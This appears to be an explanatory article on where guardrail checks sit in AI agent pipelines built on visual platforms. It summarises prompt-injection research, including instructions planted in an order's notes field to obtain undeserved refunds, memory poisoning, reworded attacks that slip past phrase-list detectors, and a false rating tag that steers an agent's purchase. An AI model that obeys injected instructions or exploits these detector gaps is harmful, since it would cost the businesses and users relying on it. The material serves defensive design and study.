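# Where safety checks get placed when non-specialists build AI agent pipelines from ready-made blocks

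## How a pipeline is built from blocks, and the points where a check can sit

An agent pipeline is a set of connected steps in which a language model reads material, calls other programs, and produces a reply or an action. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text back, a pipeline can also look up a record, send an email or move money. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives three differences between agents and chatbots. Agents have delegated authority, so a bad output may become a transaction or a database change. They store information from one step to the next. They also read web pages, support tickets, emails and PDFs, any of which can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

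Programmers can write such a pipeline in code, but a visual platform lets people draw it. In n8n, an automation platform, the main screen is a canvas where the user adds and connects nodes (*Key concept glossary*). "Node" is the usual word for a block, a ready-made step such as sending an email or querying a model, for which the builder only fills in the settings. Dify, Flowise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio work in a similar way. So did Agent Builder, which OpenAI launched in *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) and later scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

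Most of these platforms also offer safety checks. A check is any step that inspects text or a proposed action and can pass, change, hold or stop it. Vendors call it a guardrail, a filter or a moderation step. The builder chooses where to place the check, which determines what it inspects.

Many builders are not programmers, and few of those have any security training. In *Not Another Workflow Builder*, Chase (2025) says companies want visual tools because engineers are scarce and the people who know what an agent should do are often not technical. But Chase thinks the average non-technical user still finds these tools hard, and that a task of any complexity soon becomes a tangle of blocks and lines. Chase's company, LangChain, makes tools for building agents in code, so this is partly a competitor's opinion. However, in *CHATDIFY*, Fan and Ma (2026), who work on Dify, also call manual configuration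 slow, error-prone and daunting for people without a technical background. Their remedy is software that writes the pipeline from a plain-language request. n8n now has an assistant that does this too, so a builder may run blocks that no person placed.

### Blocks, lines and attachments

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study of public n8n workflows, describes four kinds of block. Trigger blocks start a run, such as when an email arrives. App blocks read or change something in another service. Core blocks supply general functions such as an if/else fork or a schedule. AI blocks come in clusters, each with one root block and smaller blocks attached to it.

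The agent block is the root of such a cluster, and four sorts of thing commonly hang from it.

- **A model.** This is the language model that reads everything the pipeline puts before it and writes what comes next.
- **Tools.** A tool is a function the model can ask for. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The model's request is a tool call, and what the program sends back is a tool result.
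- **A document store.** Retrieval means fetching the passages that seem relevant to a question from a store of files, or from the web, and putting them before the model.
- **Memory.** This is text the pipeline keeps from earlier. ByteChef's *AI Agent*, the manual page for another visual platform's agent block, distinguishes chat memory, which replays the current conversation, from a lasting memory of facts that the agent chose to keep and that every later conversation can draw on.

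The builder can also restrict what the model fills in. In one ByteChef example, a support agent posts outage reports to a Slack channel. The builder sets the channel, which the model cannot see or change, and the model writes only the message text.

Most blocks work in a fixed order, but in an agent block the model picks which tools to call and when. n8n contrasts this with a chain, which calls a model and other components in a set sequence. A canvas therefore shows which tools an agent may use, but the calls the agent makes in a run depend on what it reads during that run.

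The lines between blocks are also easy to misread. Some lines in Tang and colleagues' data carry the run from one block to the next, while others only record which model, tool or memory belongs to which agent, and the researchers had to separate the two. In Flowise, the lines set the path of the run, while tools, document stores and memory are settings inside the agent block, as @toi500 explains in *Agentflow V2*. Other settings may not appear in the diagram at all. One n8n workflow polls a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, but Tang and colleagues had to open the underlying file to find that interval.

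This limits where a check can go. The guardrail block in OpenAI's *Node reference* tests the output of the block before it. Flowise has a separate Retriever block, which runs wherever the builder places it, so a check of that kind could sit on the line leaving it. When the agent does its own searching, the passages arrive inside the agent block, and the canvas has no line where a check on them could sit. The builder then needs a check that attaches to the agent or to the tool itself.

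### One message through a shop's support assistant

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchenware shop has built a support assistant on a visual platform. The pipeline has a trigger for incoming messages, an agent block, and a final block that sends the reply. The agent block has a model, a document store that holds the returns policy, persistent memory, and two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds.

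A customer writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked, and asks for the money back. The platform gives the model this message, the owner's standing instructions and anything stored in memory about the customer. The agent searches the returns policy and finds a passage saying that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days. It calls the lookup tool with the order number, which returns the date, the item, the price of $60, the delivery address and a notes field. Customers can type in that field at checkout, and the courier can add to it, so the model will read text written by people outside the shop. The agent compares the date with the policy and proposes a refund of $60 on order 1042. The payment program carries it out. The agent then writes to the customer, and a line about the refund stays in memory for next time.

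A check could sit at six points on this route.

| Placement | What passes there | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The complaint about the kettle | Anyone who can reach the assistant |
| Retrieved documents | The passage from the returns policy | The owner, or anyone who can add files to the store |
| Tool results | The order record, including the notes field | The shop's software, the customer, the courier |
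| Stored memory | Notes kept from earlier conversations | The model, working from whatever it read then |
| Proposed tool call | "Refund, order 1042, $60" | The model |
| Final reply | The answer to the customer | The model |

Vendors count these points differently. Microsoft's Foundry service for building agents supports four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for attaching checks to agents. It has eight points: the same four, plus the start and end of the agent's session, just before anything goes to the model, and just after the model responds. Neither list has a separate point for retrieved documents or memory, though a check on the full context going to the model would cover both.

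They have separate rows because they can reach the model by different routes. ByteChef offers two ways to connect a document store. A retrieval slot fetches passages and adds them to the prompt on every turn, even when the question doesn't need them. A search tool runs only when the model calls it. The same sentence from the returns policy is therefore part of the prompt if the owner uses the slot, but a tool result if the owner uses the search tool. A check that reads only tool results would miss the sentence if it came through the slot.

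### What a check can see from where it sits

A check covers only the data that passes through the point where it sits. In the shop, a check on the user's message covers the complaint about the kettle. It finishes before the agent opens the order record, so the contents of the notes field can't affect its result.

Microsoft's Foundry documentation gives the example of an agent with a control for violent content on user input and output, but none on tool calls or tool responses. Foundry then scans the user's question and the final answer, but not what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool sends back. The sample canvas OpenAI used to introduce Agent Builder had a similar layout. Its customer-service pipeline had a check for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) just after the start and a check for invented facts just before the end. Between them were an agent that sorted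 requests, a fork, and three more agents for returns, retention and information. The canvas showed no checks in this middle section, though there may have been some in the agent blocks' settings, which were not visible.

A check at the right point may still receive too little information. Microsoft notes that the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs often receive only isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far. Suppose the shop's owner puts a check on proposed refunds. The check receives only an order number and an amount, and $60 looks ordinary. To tell whether the refund is right, it would also need the order record and the returns policy, which somebody has to connect to it.

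### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Placement matters most for prompt injection, an attempt to divert a model by putting instructions into the text it reads. In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's message. For example, a customer sends the shop's assistant a complaint that includes instructions to issue a refund the policy rules out. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the model reads later. For example, someone types them into the notes field at checkout, and weeks later the lookup tool returns them to the model in an ordinary order record.

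Kim and colleagues describe the indirect attacker as someone who has no access to the agent and can only alter things it may read. They call this attacker the most constrained kind they consider, but highly realistic. In a shop, the attacker can also be the user. A dishonest customer can plant the instructions in the notes and then send a harmless message about a kettle, and a check on the user's message will find nothing wrong.

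Definitions of prompt injection vary a little. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares them to phishing emails. That definition excludes a customer who argues directly for an undeserved refund. Kim and colleagues count both, and their wider definition is more useful for deciding where to put a check.

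A language model can follow instructions in an order record because it doesn't keep commands and data apart. It receives the owner's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's note as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this problem with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop that reliably because a database can separate commands from data. David C concludes that programmers may never be able to fix prompt injection as fully as they fixed SQL injection. David C therefore advises assuming that an attacker can take control of the model, and asking what the worst outcome would be if that attacker had direct access to its tools,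 which for the shop means the refund tool.

Two related attacks can enter at the same points. Kim and colleagues define malicious data injection as planting text that contains no instructions, only false or harmful data that the agent then uses. An example would be a note falsely recording that a parcel was returned. A check that looks for hidden instructions would miss it. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets instructions or false facts into the agent's memory. If the shop's assistant stores them, it may act on them in conversations with other customers long after the original message is gone.

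### Harms that need no attacker

Checks also exist for unintended harm. The order record holds a delivery address, so if the agent looks up the wrong order, it may put a stranger's address in its reply. Personal data can also leave through a tool call, such as an email the agent sends. Microsoft's list of risks for Foundry includes personal data, harmful content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and task adherence, which concerns whether the agent is keeping to its task.

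An agent can also make plain mistakes. Tang and colleagues give the examples of an agent that picks the right tool but passes it the wrong argument, and one that finds the right information but sends it to the wrong block. In the shop, the agent might refund $600 on a $60 kettle, or refund order 1024 instead of 1042, even though the customer's message was honest, the policy was accurate and the notes field was empty. The error first appears in the proposed tool call, so a check has to sit there, before the payment program runs, to prevent it.

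## Checks on the user's message and on the final reply

The easiest places to put a check are the two ends of the pipeline. An input check reads the user's message before the agent starts work, and an output check reads the reply before it goes to the user. Both sit on lines the builder can see on the canvas and turn text into a decision in much the same way.

### How a check reaches a decision

The check starts by scoring the text. The method that takes the least computation is a set of rules, such as a list of forbidden words or a pattern that matches card numbers. Rules run almost instantly and always give the same answer for the same text, but they only match what their author thought of. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test of prompt injection detectors, included one set of keyword rules for comparison. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 22.9% of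 a separate set of harmless prompts that touched on security or looked like instructions.

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It gives each new message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the message is to be an attack.

The third option is a second language model. The builder writes a description of what to allow or refuse, and the model returns a verdict on each message. Kim and colleagues say that language models usually defend better than small classifiers and handle a wider range of input, but cost more and take longer. Their verdicts also depend on how the builder words the description. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of such checks, tried four wordings on the same set of indirect injections and harmless prompts. Depending on the wording, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% and the false alarm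 rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. A builder who types a description into a settings box probably doesn't realize that the wording can affect both rates this much.

The builder can then set a threshold, though many will keep the default. If the threshold is 0.5, a message that scores 0.8 counts as an attack and one that scores 0.3 doesn't. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless messages.

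The last step is deciding what to do when a check flags something. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists three actions, which the builder sets separately for input and output. "Block" replaces the text with a standard message. "Mask" replaces personal details with a tag such as {NAME}. "Detect" only records the result, which is useful for trying out a check before relying on it.

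The pipeline then branches. On a canvas, one line may lead to the agent and another to a polite refusal or a member of staff. Some platforms give the builder less choice. According to Neptune Software's *Agent guardrails*, the manual page for another agent platform, a failed input check raises an error and stops the run. Builders can chain several checks, and the page recommends putting simple rules before models so that an obviously bad message fails before anything expensive runs.

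### Why most blocked messages can be harmless

When malicious messages are rare, most of the messages a check blocks can be harmless, even if it catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless ones. Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. The check stops 95 of the 100 malicious messages, but also 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 2,093 messages it blocks, only about 4.5% are malicious.

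In general, if p is the share of messages that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of blocked messages that are malicious = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct from 4.5% to only 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

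For a small shop with 1,000 messages a month, this means roughly one attack and 20 customers who get a refusal when they ask about a kettle. The customers complain, while the stopped attack leaves only a line in a log. On the evidence they have, owners could reasonably raise the threshold, switch the check to "detect", or turn it off.

Real detectors give similar figures. Shire and Kim trained two classifiers that did very well on text like their training data, then calculated how they would perform with one attack per 1,000 messages. Only 7.0% of the messages flagged by the better classifier would be attacks, and only 3.8% of those flagged by the other. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies a related kind of detector, which checks an agent's run for signs of hijacking. Even with attacks in 2% of runs, one detector that ranked runs well raised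 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. The better of Shire and Kim's classifiers blocked about 31% of harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they touched on security, instructions or how models behave. This was a stress test, and a kitchenware shop would see far fewer such messages than a software company's help desk. But Shire and Kim could also inspect a third, simpler detector, and the words that raised its score included "instructions", "guidelines" and "tool". A customer who has lost the instructions for a coffee machine would use one of these words, though one word alone may not trigger a block.

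Shire and Kim tried every threshold and found none that kept overall performance high while blocking fewer than 10% of the harmless prompts in the stress test. In one run of the better classifier, 32.1% of these prompts scored 0.9 or higher, meaning they were wrongly rated as very likely to be harmful.

Some products do much better. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open checks, found that a detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, about 24% of the messages it blocked would be malicious, which an owner might well accept. But in the same comparison, every detector built for jailbreaks wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

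A detector's performance also depends on whether the attacks resemble its training data. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on familiar text, Shire and Kim's better classifier caught 98.4% of attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several detectors on unfamiliar data at the same false-alarm rate, and they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. At their default thresholds, two versions of the Prompt Guard detector missed more than 90% of attacks. A builder who uses a ready-made check with its default settings can find out which of these situations applies only by testing the check on the shop's own messages.

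### Persona Guardrail: describing what the agent is for

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on both the user's message and the reply in its customer-facing agents. A language model decides whether each message falls within a written list of what the agent is for, whereas most checks look for attacks. For example, a ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice, even though the question is innocent.

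The team considered four ways to build the check. Comparing each message with stored examples was fastest, but someone had to maintain the examples for every agent, and the method worked poorly on new kinds of request. A specially trained classifier did well on agents it had been trained on and worse on new ones. Combining stored examples with a language model worked well but was complicated to run. The team chose a language model alone, which outputs a single token, either allow or block.

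When choosing a model, Uber accepted more missed attacks in return for hardly ever turning away a real customer. The model it deployed approved 99% to 100% of harmless requests, while the smallest one it tried approved only 49% to 67%. But the deployed model also let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% to 12% for the other models. Speed also mattered, because Uber wanted nearly all calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. The deployed model took 95 milliseconds for a typical message, and its closest rival took 150.

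To compare ways of writing the list, Pal and colleagues built a test covering four imaginary agents, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main comparison used 2,000 messages and replies, of which 1,004 were harmless. Of the other 996, about half were attacks and half were requests outside the agent's job. They tried five configurations:

- a general description of the agent, with no list
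- a list of allowed requests
- the same list after one round of corrections based on its mistakes
- a list of forbidden requests only
- allowed and forbidden lists together

| Configuration | Correctly blocked | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 747 | 249 | 37 | 967 |
| Allowed list | 897 | 99 | 37 | 967 |
| Corrected allowed list | 949 | 47 | 36 | 968 |
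| Forbidden list only | 508 | 488 | 87 | 917 |
| Both lists | 976 | 20 | 82 | 922 |

The forbidden list did by far the worst. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, because nobody can list everything an agent isn't for. The allowed list cut the misses from 249 to 99 without blocking any more harmless messages, and the corrections cut them to 47. That last count could be too low, since the corrections came from mistakes on this same test. But when the team split the data and scored each version on messages that weren't used to develop it, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%.

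This is encouraging for builders without security training. The shop's owner may know nothing about prompt injection but can write down that the assistant handles orders, returns and questions about kitchenware. The corrections are harder, because someone has to read the mistakes and decide whether each one falls within that scope.

Adding the forbidden list to the corrected allowed list reduces misses from 47 to 20 but raises wrongly blocked messages from 36 to 82. The two options look nearly even on this test, and Pal and colleagues prefer the allowed list alone because its overall accuracy is slightly higher. But about half the test messages deserve blocking, far more than in ordinary traffic. If 1 message in 100 deserved it, adding the forbidden list would be a bad choice for most shops, because over 100,000 messages it would catch about 27 more bad ones and wrongly block about 4,500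 more good ones.

Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the check wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. A new version first classifies real messages in the background without affecting anyone, and a person has to approve it before it goes live. A small business could copy the background test by using a "detect" setting and spending an hour reading the log.

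The authors explicitly limit the study to an attacker who types messages as a user and can't alter documents, tools or memory. The check doesn't inspect the agent's actions between the user's message and the final reply, and the results don't measure how well it would stop indirect prompt injection. The counts also combine messages and replies, so they don't show how much checking each one contributes.

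### What a second check on the reply adds

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defends chatbots against jailbreaks with separate checks on the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The input check compares each message with known jailbreaks and with summaries of jailbreak techniques from research papers. The output check compares the reply with replies that earlier jailbreaks produced. The researchers tested the system on more than 1,400 harmful prompts aimed at three older models, which they chose for their weak built-in defences.

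With one of these models, the input check alone detected 93.1% of the jailbreaks, and adding the output check raised this to 93.9%. With the other two, adding the output check raised detection by about two percentage points.

Those figures may understate how well the output check works, since many of the prompts would never have produced a harmful reply. Chang and colleagues looked separately at the jailbreaks that made the first model produce unsafe output. The input check missed 13.7% of these, and the output check caught 15.9% of the ones it missed. Out of 1,000 such attacks, about 137 get past the input check, the output check stops about 22 of them, and about 115 reach the user. Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety model from Meta, did worse on both checks, missing 40.8% on input and catching 13.7% of those on output.

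So a second check of a similar kind helps modestly against jailbreaks, and it may not catch most of what the first one lets through. This evidence comes from one study of chatbots, though, and may not apply to every pair of checks. In this system, the output check also helps improve the input check, because the system adds any message that only the output check caught to the input check's store of known attacks. The input check detected 3.3% of attacks with an empty store and 80% after about 90 examples.

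The system is slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds per message for the input check and another 3.6 for the output check, mostly spent waiting for an outside model to respond. A message costs about $0.006 if it stops at the first check and $0.009 if it goes through both. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless messages.

An output check can also catch problems unrelated to jailbreaks. For example, a wrong lookup might put a stranger's address in the reply, or the agent might invent a returns policy. In both cases the customer's message is harmless, so only a check on the reply can detect the problem.

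### What each end is too early or too late to catch

The input check finishes before the agent fetches anything, so even a perfect classifier there can't catch instructions in the order's notes field. Real classifiers can also miss attacks in the message itself. In *BELLS-O*, the typical check caught only 11.6% of harmful requests disguised in one particular way.

The output check has the opposite problem of running too late. By the time the shop's agent writes "I've refunded your $60", the payment program has already sent the money, and blocking the message doesn't bring it back. Blocking it may make things worse, since the customer sees an error message, assumes the refund failed and asks again. The check may well find nothing to block, because a polite confirmation of a refund looks the same whether or not the customer was entitled to it. If the agent emailed someone's address to an attacker,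 the final reply might not mention the email.

Even an input check can come too late if the platform runs it at the same time as the agent, as OpenAI's toolkit for building agents in code does by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used a tool when the check flags the message. The builder can make the agent wait for the check instead, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. That surely includes an assistant that can issue refunds. In the same toolkit, output checks run only on the last agent in a chain, so one attached to an earlier agent has no effect.

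With streaming, the user sees the reply as the model writes it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), a paper on output checks, points out that each release of text is irreversible, so a check that waits for the whole reply may find a problem after the user has read it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this risk in OpenAI's own checks. By default, the user waits until every check has finished, but with streaming on, the output checks run alongside the text and forbidden content "may briefly appear". In Neptune Software's product, a failed output check doesn't retract text already sent, so the program that displays the reply has to handle it.

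AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of the reply until the check has scanned it. A faster mode sends pieces immediately and blocks only those that come after the check finds a problem. But the faster mode can't mask personal data, so someone's address would go out in full.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks replies one sentence at a time, which can add little delay. It reports an average reply of 160 tokens (pieces of words) in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check would add 0.58 seconds in total, but if the model writes the next sentence during each check, only the final check adds to the total. At 50 tokens a second, the first sentence could reach the customer after about a quarter of a second, whereas the customer would wait more than three seconds for a check on the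 complete reply. However, each check lacks the context of later sentences, so a sentence may reach the customer before the next one shows that it is harmful.

None of these settings affects the refund. Holding back the reply protects its reader but does not control when the agent's tools run.

### When checking only the message is enough

There is a decent case for checking only the input. Blocking a message at that stage avoids running the main model or calling any tools. An output check has to wait for the model to finish, or at least to write a sentence, and Kim and colleagues note that it usually has more text to process. Adding one may also catch little more, as Chang and colleagues found. Some products check only the input by default, including a Kong add-on that passes traffic through Amazon's checks, according to its manual page, *AI AWS Guardrails*.

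Whether these checks are adequate depends on what the assistant can reach. Kim and colleagues describe the simplest kind of chatbot as one with no tools, memory, outside data or sensitive information. The only route for an attack is from the user's message to the model's reply, so an input check covers everything an attacker can write. A successful attack produces bad text, usually shown to the person who asked for it.

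Suppose the shop's owner had built only an assistant that suggests recipes for whatever pan the customer bought. An input check would probably be enough, provided that it finishes before the model starts, the owner's standing instructions contain nothing secret, and the owner can accept an occasional wrong or embarrassing answer. The check should also cover the whole conversation, since a user can spread an attack over several messages that each look fine. Pal and colleagues list this as future work for their own check, which covers one turn at a time. An assistant that gives advice on medicines or talks to children should have an output check even if it has no tools.

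Problems arise as pipelines grow. A few weeks later, the owner connects the order lookup so that the assistant can see which pan the customer bought. This takes one new block and one new line. The input check still runs as before, but it doesn't cover the notes field, which the model now also reads.

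## Checks on retrieved documents, tool results and memory

In n8n, the line between the order lookup and the agent block only means that the agent may use the tool. The order record returns to the model inside the agent block, where the shop's owner can't insert another block to check it. The owner might expect to be able to put a check on the line, because it looks like all the others on the canvas.

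### Lines that carry data and lines that attach a tool

A main-flow line carries data from one block to the next. The builder can delete it, put a check between the two blocks and connect the check to both. The line to the order lookup, however, is an attachment line, which is a setting drawn as a line. In the workflows that Tang and colleagues studied, about one line in five is an attachment line.

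The shop's main flow therefore has only two lines where a check can sit, one before the agent block and one after it. The policy search, the order lookup and the proposed refund all happen between those lines, but the canvas looks fully covered once both lines have a check.

### Getting a check between a tool and the model

The check block described in n8n's *Guardrails* reads whatever text the builder maps into it, typically a user's message or a model's response. It could also read a tool result, but only if that result appears on a main-flow line. NeuralTrust, a security company with its own check block for n8n, says n8n gives other programs no way to step in between a tool and the model inside the agent's loop. NeuralTrust also sells a gateway for this traffic, so it has a commercial reason to point out the gap. n8n lets a person approve a particular tool before it runs, according to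 n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, but that person can't check the result because it doesn't exist yet.

One workaround is to attach the check to the agent as another tool. NeuralTrust's block allows this, but the company warns that the model may not call the check, or may call it and fail to act on the result. An agent that has already read hidden instructions can't be relied on to run the check.

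A better workaround is to turn the tool into a small workflow. n8n has a tool block that runs a second workflow and gives its output to the agent. The shop's owner could build one that receives an order number, looks up the order, checks the record and returns it. The check is possible because the record now travels along a main-flow line. n8n doesn't present this block as a security measure, but the way it works allows this use.

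The owner would have to do this for every tool that returns outside text, and decide what the second workflow returns when the check fails, because the agent will read that too. n8n's manual warns that if the second workflow isn't published, the tool call fails and the agent receives the error text as the tool result. That error is easy to miss inside a longer answer.

Document stores also need checks. n8n's *Vector Store Question Answer Tool* block answers an agent's questions from stored passages. A check on its output would cover the answer but not the passages behind it, where any hidden instructions would be. If the owner controls how files get into the store, it may be simpler to check each file when it is added.

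Some platforms attach checks to the agent itself. ByteChef's *Guardrails* describes a dedicated slot on the agent block for checks on the user's messages, any answer a person gives to a tool, and the model's response. It doesn't list tool results. ByteChef recommends masking personal data so that values from tools or documents don't appear in the reply, but the model has already read those values by the time the reply is masked.

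Other products, including Microsoft's Foundry, do check tool results, though Microsoft still labels this feature a preview. According to OpenAI, a tool check in its toolkit for programmers runs only on the tools it is attached to, so a builder has to remember to attach one to each new tool. Under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, according to Microsoft, a check on tool output uses only the information that the host program passes to it, so it takes earlier tool calls into account only if the host includes them.

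A pipeline can check memory when it stores an item or when it reads one. A check on writing runs once per item, while a check on reading runs every time but also covers items stored before the owner added the check. ByteChef partially checks memory on reading, because most of its model-based input checks also receive the earlier turns of the conversation if the agent has chat memory.

### ChannelGuard: one rule at six points

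*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline with a check at every handover. The pipeline is written in code, so it can have checks where a canvas might not allow them. One model plans the task and divides it among three workers. Each worker receives a tool result and text from shared memory, and a final model combines their answers.

The checks, which the paper calls gates, sit at six points:

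- between the user and the planner
- between the planner and the workers
- on the workers' output
- between the tool and the workers
- between memory and the workers
- before the final model

Every gate applies the same rule. It compares each sentence with a fixed list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small language model first turns the sentence and the phrase into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. The rule then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This measure, the cosine, is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The risk score of a text t is the highest match between any of its sentences s and any phrase b on the list B:

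risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)), over all s in t and all b in B

where e(s) and e(b) are the embeddings. Because the rule scores sentences separately, an attacker can't dilute one bad sentence with a page of harmless text.

The gates block text that scores 0.60 or more, trim text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences, and pass anything lower unchanged. They blocked one poisoned tool result, which scored 0.952, and one poisoned memory, which scored 0.714.

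The team tested GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, two Claude models, and two small open models run on a laptop, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five date from 2024 or 2025. Each combination of model, attack and defence had 30 cases, built on the same 30 general-knowledge questions. An attack counted as successful if a harmless test word appeared in the final answer.

| Attack | GPT-5, without → with gates | Qwen | Llama |
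|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's message | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| The same, reworded to avoid the list | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |
| Instructions in a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Instructions in memory (four kinds) | 0% → 0% | 5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The Claude models faced only one tool attack and two of the memory attacks, and none succeeded, with or without the gates.

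The clear improvement is against direct injection on the two open models, Qwen and Llama. Hossain and colleagues removed the gates one at a time to find out which was responsible. Removing the gate on the user's message raised the attack success rate from 3.3% to 73.3% on Qwen and from 10% to 76.7% on Llama. Removing any other gate changed nothing on either model.

The researchers ran this comparison only with attacks in the user's message, where the input gate is bound to matter most, so it doesn't show that the other gates are unnecessary. The tool gate would probably matter most against attacks in tool results, but the researchers didn't test this.

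The samples are also small. With all gates on, direct injection succeeded against GPT-5 in 16.7% of cases in the main test, 6.7% in the gate-removal test and 10% in a third test with the same settings. The authors calculate that a rate near 50% from 30 cases is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Only the direct-injection results on Qwen and Llama were statistically significant.

### Why 30 out of 30 proves less than it seems to

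The tool gate blocked all 30 poisoned tool results on every model, 150 in total. But without any gates, only 2 of those 150 attacks had succeeded, both on Qwen, so the gate could have prevented at most two successful attacks.

Part of the reason is that the "undefended" pipeline had some protection. The workers had standing instructions not to follow instructions found in tool results or memory, and a separate reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated their answers. In the detailed records for Qwen, this reviewer flagged an answer as unsafe in 27 of the 30 undefended tool attacks. The paper's summary counts these runs as handled safely by the model. A small shop's pipeline may have no reviewer.

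The attacks were also easy for this rule to recognise. A simulated tool returned a correct fact followed by one of only five attack texts. One phrase on the gate's list contained the test word, and that phrase produced more blocks than any other. When the team repeated the tool and memory attacks with random test words, the gates still blocked 90 of 90 on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama. So the blocks didn't depend on the test word alone, but they may still have depended on familiar attack wording.

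The reworded attacks suggest that they were, because the gates made almost no difference when the attacker expressed the same request in words unlike those on the list. A language-model check on the user's message did far better, reducing reworded attacks to zero on Qwen and Llama and to 43% on GPT-5. The researchers reworded only the user's message, so they never tested the tool gate against a reworded attack, but it applies the same rule and there is no obvious reason it would do better.

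Trimming has a similar weakness. It worked every time on tool results because the attacks in the test always came at the end, after the first two sentences. At the input gate, attacks often came first, and on Llama only 41% of trimmed messages ended safely. An attacker writing in an order's notes field can also put the instructions first.

### Borrowed safety

More usefully, Hossain and colleagues recorded what stopped each attack. They pooled 90 tool and memory attacks per model. GPT-5 without gates had no successful attacks, but Azure's own content filter stopped 54 of the 90, and the paper credits the model with stopping the other 36. The two Claude models and Llama also had no successful attacks, with no provider filter involved.

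The paper calls this *borrowed safety*, meaning protection that comes from a model or cloud provider and that the application's owner doesn't control. The owner may not know it exists, and it can disappear when the provider changes a filter or the owner changes models. Based on the paper's tests, moving from GPT-5 on Azure to one of the open models would leave the success rate of tool and memory attacks near zero, but the success rate of direct injections would rise from about one in three to about four in five. On a visual platform, this change may only require selecting a different model in the model block's settings, and the rest of the canvas would look the same.

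By contrast, *owned safety* is a check that the application itself runs and that its owner can inspect, test and keep when the model changes. ChannelGuard gives the same verdict on the same text whatever model the pipeline uses, but its coverage still varied between models. For attacks that planted fake records of a user's consent in memory, the memory gate blocked 20 of 30 on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier behaviour changed the text that reached the gate. None of those attacks succeeded even without gates, so an owner who looked only at the success rate would not notice the difference.

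An owner can apply the same idea without special software by running a few harmless mock attacks through the pipeline, then looking in the log to see which step stopped each one. If the check's own log is empty, something else stopped the attacks.

### PIPES: checking facts as well as instructions

ChannelGuard looks for text that resembles an attack, so a planted false fact with no instructions in it would probably pass. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 3.9 and a competitor is rated 4.5. The first restaurant's owner can't change its rating but can edit its descriptive tags, and adds a claim there that the rating is now 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and orders from the first restaurant.

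A check on the proposed order finds nothing wrong, because the user asked to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The agent made the mistake earlier, when it accepted a claim about ratings from a field that only the restaurant controls.

PIPES checks data before the model reads it. A language model checks whether each part of a tool's response contains the kind of information it is supposed to contain, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For example, the notes field in an order record might be described as holding delivery requests from the customer or courier. A note about leaving the parcel with a neighbour would pass, but a note that the shop has approved a double refund would fail, even if it were true, because customers and couriers have no authority over refunds.

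Web pages and emails can be about almost anything, so a fixed description wouldn't help much. For them, PIPES also uses the earlier steps of the run. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, an email from another sender with different instructions doesn't fit those steps. PIPES then removes the whole suspect part and lets the run continue.

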